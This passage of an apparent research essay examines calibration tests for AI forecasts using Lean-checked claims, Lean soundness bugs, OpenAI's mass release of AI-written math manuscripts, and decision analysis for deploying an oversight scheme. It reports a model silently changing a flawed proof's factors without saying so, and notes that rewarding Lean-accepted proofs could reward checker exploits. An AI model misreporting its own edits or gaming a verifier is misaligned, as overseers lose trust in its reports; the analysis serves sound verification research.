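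Some claims will still be open at the deadline, and a few might be independent of Lean's axioms. Even a small number of these can spoil the result. Suppose a predictor gives 0.95 to 60 claims, and 46 turn out true, four turn out false and ten remain open. The true share could be from 46/60 to 56/60, or 77% to 93%. It would therefore help to include many claims that a computer is certain to settle, and to report them separately.

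### How many claims are enough?

Suppose the organisers want to know whether claims that the predictor puts at 0.95 come true 95% of the time or only 85%. They want at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a calibrated predictor of overconfidence, and at least an 80% chance of catching one whose true rate is 85%. The usual approximation for the number of independent claims is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]²,

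which is about 43.5. So they need about 45 claims. An exact calculation gives 52, because the number of false claims has to be whole. With 52 claims, they would call the predictor overconfident if six or more turned out false. A calibrated predictor would fail this test 4.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% would fail it 81% of the time.

Only eight of the alignment claims described earlier have been settled. Even if a predictor had given all eight a probability of 0.95 in advance, the test would require at least three failures to stay under the 5% limit, and it would detect the overconfident predictor only about 11% of the time. Researchers settled four of the eight in 2026. At that rate, it would take 13 years to collect 52 settled claims, assuming the predictor gave each one 0.95.

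Using lemmas would speed this up, but lemmas from the same paper tend to be true or false together. Suppose 13 papers contribute ten lemmas each. If the outcomes within a paper have a correlation of 0.1, the 130 lemmas provide about as much information as 130/(1 + 9 × 0.1) = 68 independent ones, which is enough. If the correlation is 0.5, they provide only as much as 24. The organisers would therefore probably have to rely on claims from neighbouring fields and use the few alignment claims to look for large errors.

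Testing on more claims doesn't correct for misformalised ones. If misformalisation makes one in ten recorded outcomes wrong, a calibrated predictor will appear to be right on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the claims to which it assigns 0.95, which is almost the same rate as the overconfident predictor's.

### What a Lean proof settles

When Lean accepts a proof, its kernel, the small program that checks every step, has confirmed that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the file. Some files also assume unproved facts, as in the geometry experiment, but Khaitan and colleagues consider their counterexamples essentially unconditional because the files write out each object and prove all its properties. Rute (2025) argued in a discussion among Lean users that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

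A written argument can be wrong even when Lean accepts the formal proof based on it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

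They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five and so proves less. They don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs.

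This hardly matters for a calibration test, which only requires knowing whether the statement is true. It matters more to a developer who reads the written proof to learn why a scheme works.

The larger risk is that a correct proof settles a different question from the one people care about. OpenAI announced in October that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile but specific blog post, points out that the official problem description excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved, unless it comes with further properties. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a group of physicists who later assessed the work mainly checked that the Lean matched the claims in words. That check can't show that those claims answer the original problem.

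Alignment research already has this difficulty. *What comes with cheap math?* describes using Claude to prove theorems about when one logical inductor can justifiably trust another, as a model of people trusting AI. Its author asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, and several times found big gaps between the claim and what Lean had verified. He also warns that adding assumptions is an easy way to complete a proof, and that Lean can't check whether a model of the world is good.

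### Could Lean itself be wrong?

A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a proof checker accept a false statement. Lean had two in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed a malicious program running alongside the kernel to make the kernel accept anything. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), this bug did not affect Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

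The other bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

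NIST's *CVE-2026-72844* records that the kernel had failed to check parts of certain nested definitions. The exploit worked even with Comparator. The independent checker Nanoda did not have this bug, but Lean notes that Kumar had exploited a separate bug in Nanoda at the same time. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* adds that people have found soundness bugs in many other proof assistants.

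Specialists disagree about whether such an exploit could stay hidden. In 2026 two of them bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-written proof that passes Comparator would fool experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. Such a proof might appear because companies train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, which also rewards any exploit the models find, and because a flaw is easy to miss in millions of lines of code. It might not, because exploits usually need unusual code that people can search for, and because several independent checkers can examine the finished proof without running any of the code that produced it.

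The false Collatz disproof isn't much evidence for either side, because Kumar knew about the bug and a disproof of a famous conjecture was sure to get attention. A false proof of an obscure lemma about debate would get much less. The organisers of a calibration test could guard against such proofs by asking the same system to prove the negation of every lemma it has proved. If it can prove both, it has found a bug or an inconsistent assumption. This won't catch an exploit that the system uses in only one of the two proofs, so independent checkers are still necessary.

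A prior credence is still useful after Lean accepts a proof. Suppose a system finds a proof for 20% of true claims and, for 0.02% of false ones, an exploit that makes Lean accept them. If Lean accepts its proof of a claim that had a credence of 0.5, the new credence is 0.999. If the claim started at 0.01, the new credence is 0.002/(0.002 + 0.000198), or 0.91, and somebody should examine the proof more closely before relying on it.

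### Cheap proofs and the missing test cases

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. If proofs take this little computing time, a developer might reasonably ask for a proof instead of a probability.

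She would often get neither a proof nor a refutation. If each family answers one problem, the release covers about 9% of the problems posed. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only results it judged significant enough, so the true success rate could be higher. The average cost covers only the successes. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating as unverified any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt, until others can use the model and replicate the results.

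The proofs also need credences. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised another 14. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but they reflect only the problems found almost immediately. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification.

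Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November the repository listed Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

People can't check the rest quickly. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who says that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". If experts eventually confirm or reject that result, their verdict will also show whether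 the model was right. For now, a reader who can't check all 700 manuscripts needs a calibrated probability that each one is correct.

The release is more promising as a source of test cases. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 of those results have Lean proofs, three times the 52 that the test needs. A predictor whose training ended before October could forecast them, if somebody confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original claims. Some of the results surprised experts, so a predictor that repeated what mathematicians had believed would get some wrong. The collection also includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (that certain optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately). Computer scientists had long disagreed about the conjecture, and their field is much closer to debate theory than most of mathematics.

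But these results are only the model's successes, and OpenAI has not published the thousands of problems it failed to solve. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself. If so, it may have chosen statements it could prove, and the share that are true would not be evidence about conjectures that people propose. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the failures for the sake of open science. Publishing them would also make the release far more useful for testing calibration, because an experimenter could collect forecasts on the unsolved problems now and score each forecast when a later model settles the problem.

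### Deploy, prove or switch?

Suppose a developer has a new oversight scheme. A predictor assigns probability 0.9 to the theorem that honest play wins, and her engineers assign 0.7 to the theorem's assumptions holding in the real system. If these are independent, the guarantee applies with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the scheme also has a 0.5 chance of working when the guarantee doesn't apply, it works with probability 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.815.

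Suppose a working scheme is worth 10 and a failed one is worth −50. Deploying the new scheme then has an expected value of 0.815 × 10 − 0.185 × 50 = −1.1. She could switch to an older scheme that works with probability 0.95 but is slow, so success is worth only 4. Its expected value is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 50 = 1.3.

| What she knows | Chance that the new scheme works | Value of deploying it | Better choice |
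|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.815 | −1.1 | older scheme |
| The theorem is true | 0.85 | 1.0 | older scheme |
| The theorem is false | 0.50 | −20 | older scheme |
| The assumptions hold | 0.95 | 7.0 | new scheme |
| The assumptions fail | 0.50 | −20 | older scheme |
| The theorem is true and the assumptions hold | 1.00 | 10 | new scheme |

A proof has no value to her at this stage, because she would choose the older scheme whether the theorem turned out true or false. Testing the assumptions is much more valuable. With a perfect test, she would deploy the new scheme 70% of the time and the older one otherwise, for an average of 0.7 × 7.0 + 0.3 × 1.3 = 5.3, which is 4.0 more than switching to the older scheme now. If the assumptions pass the test, a proof becomes worth up to 2.1, since knowing whether the theorem is true would raise her expected value from 7.0 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 ×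 1.3 = 9.1. Real tests are imperfect and take time, so both figures are upper limits.

Looking for a proof can also change the theorem. Suppose the original is false and researchers repair it by adding an assumption, which lowers the chance that all the assumptions hold from 0.7 to 0.6. She would then have a proof, but the new scheme would work with probability 0.8 and be worth −2.0, less than before.

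### When ranking is enough

Once the assumptions have passed, the developer should deploy the new scheme if her credence in the theorem is above 0.71, so she doesn't need to know whether the right number is 0.8 or 0.9. But if a failure meant a loss of 500 instead of 50, the older scheme would have a negative expected value too. Her alternative would then be to deploy nothing, and the new scheme would be worth deploying only if her credence were above 0.96. A predictor that outputs 0.97 when the true rate is 0.95 would lead her to the wrong decision, and detecting that error would take about 540 independent claims by the same formula as before.

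Someone choosing research targets can often ignore the exact probabilities. If a funder can pay for 17 attempts at problems that cost the same and matter equally, she only needs to know how the problems rank. In the experiment by Khaitan and colleagues, the 17 problems that the model rated highest produced four solutions, while 17 chosen at random would have produced 1.8 on average. That gain is uncertain, but the funder would lose little by using the ranking.

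A funder needs the probabilities to decide how many attempts to fund. Suppose each attempt costs 1 and a solution is worth 5, so an attempt is worth funding if its chance of success is above 0.2. By the model's forecasts, all 87 attempts were worth funding, with an expected profit of 181. Nine attempts succeeded, so funding all 87 would have lost 42. Funding only the 17 highest-rated problems would have made a profit of 3.
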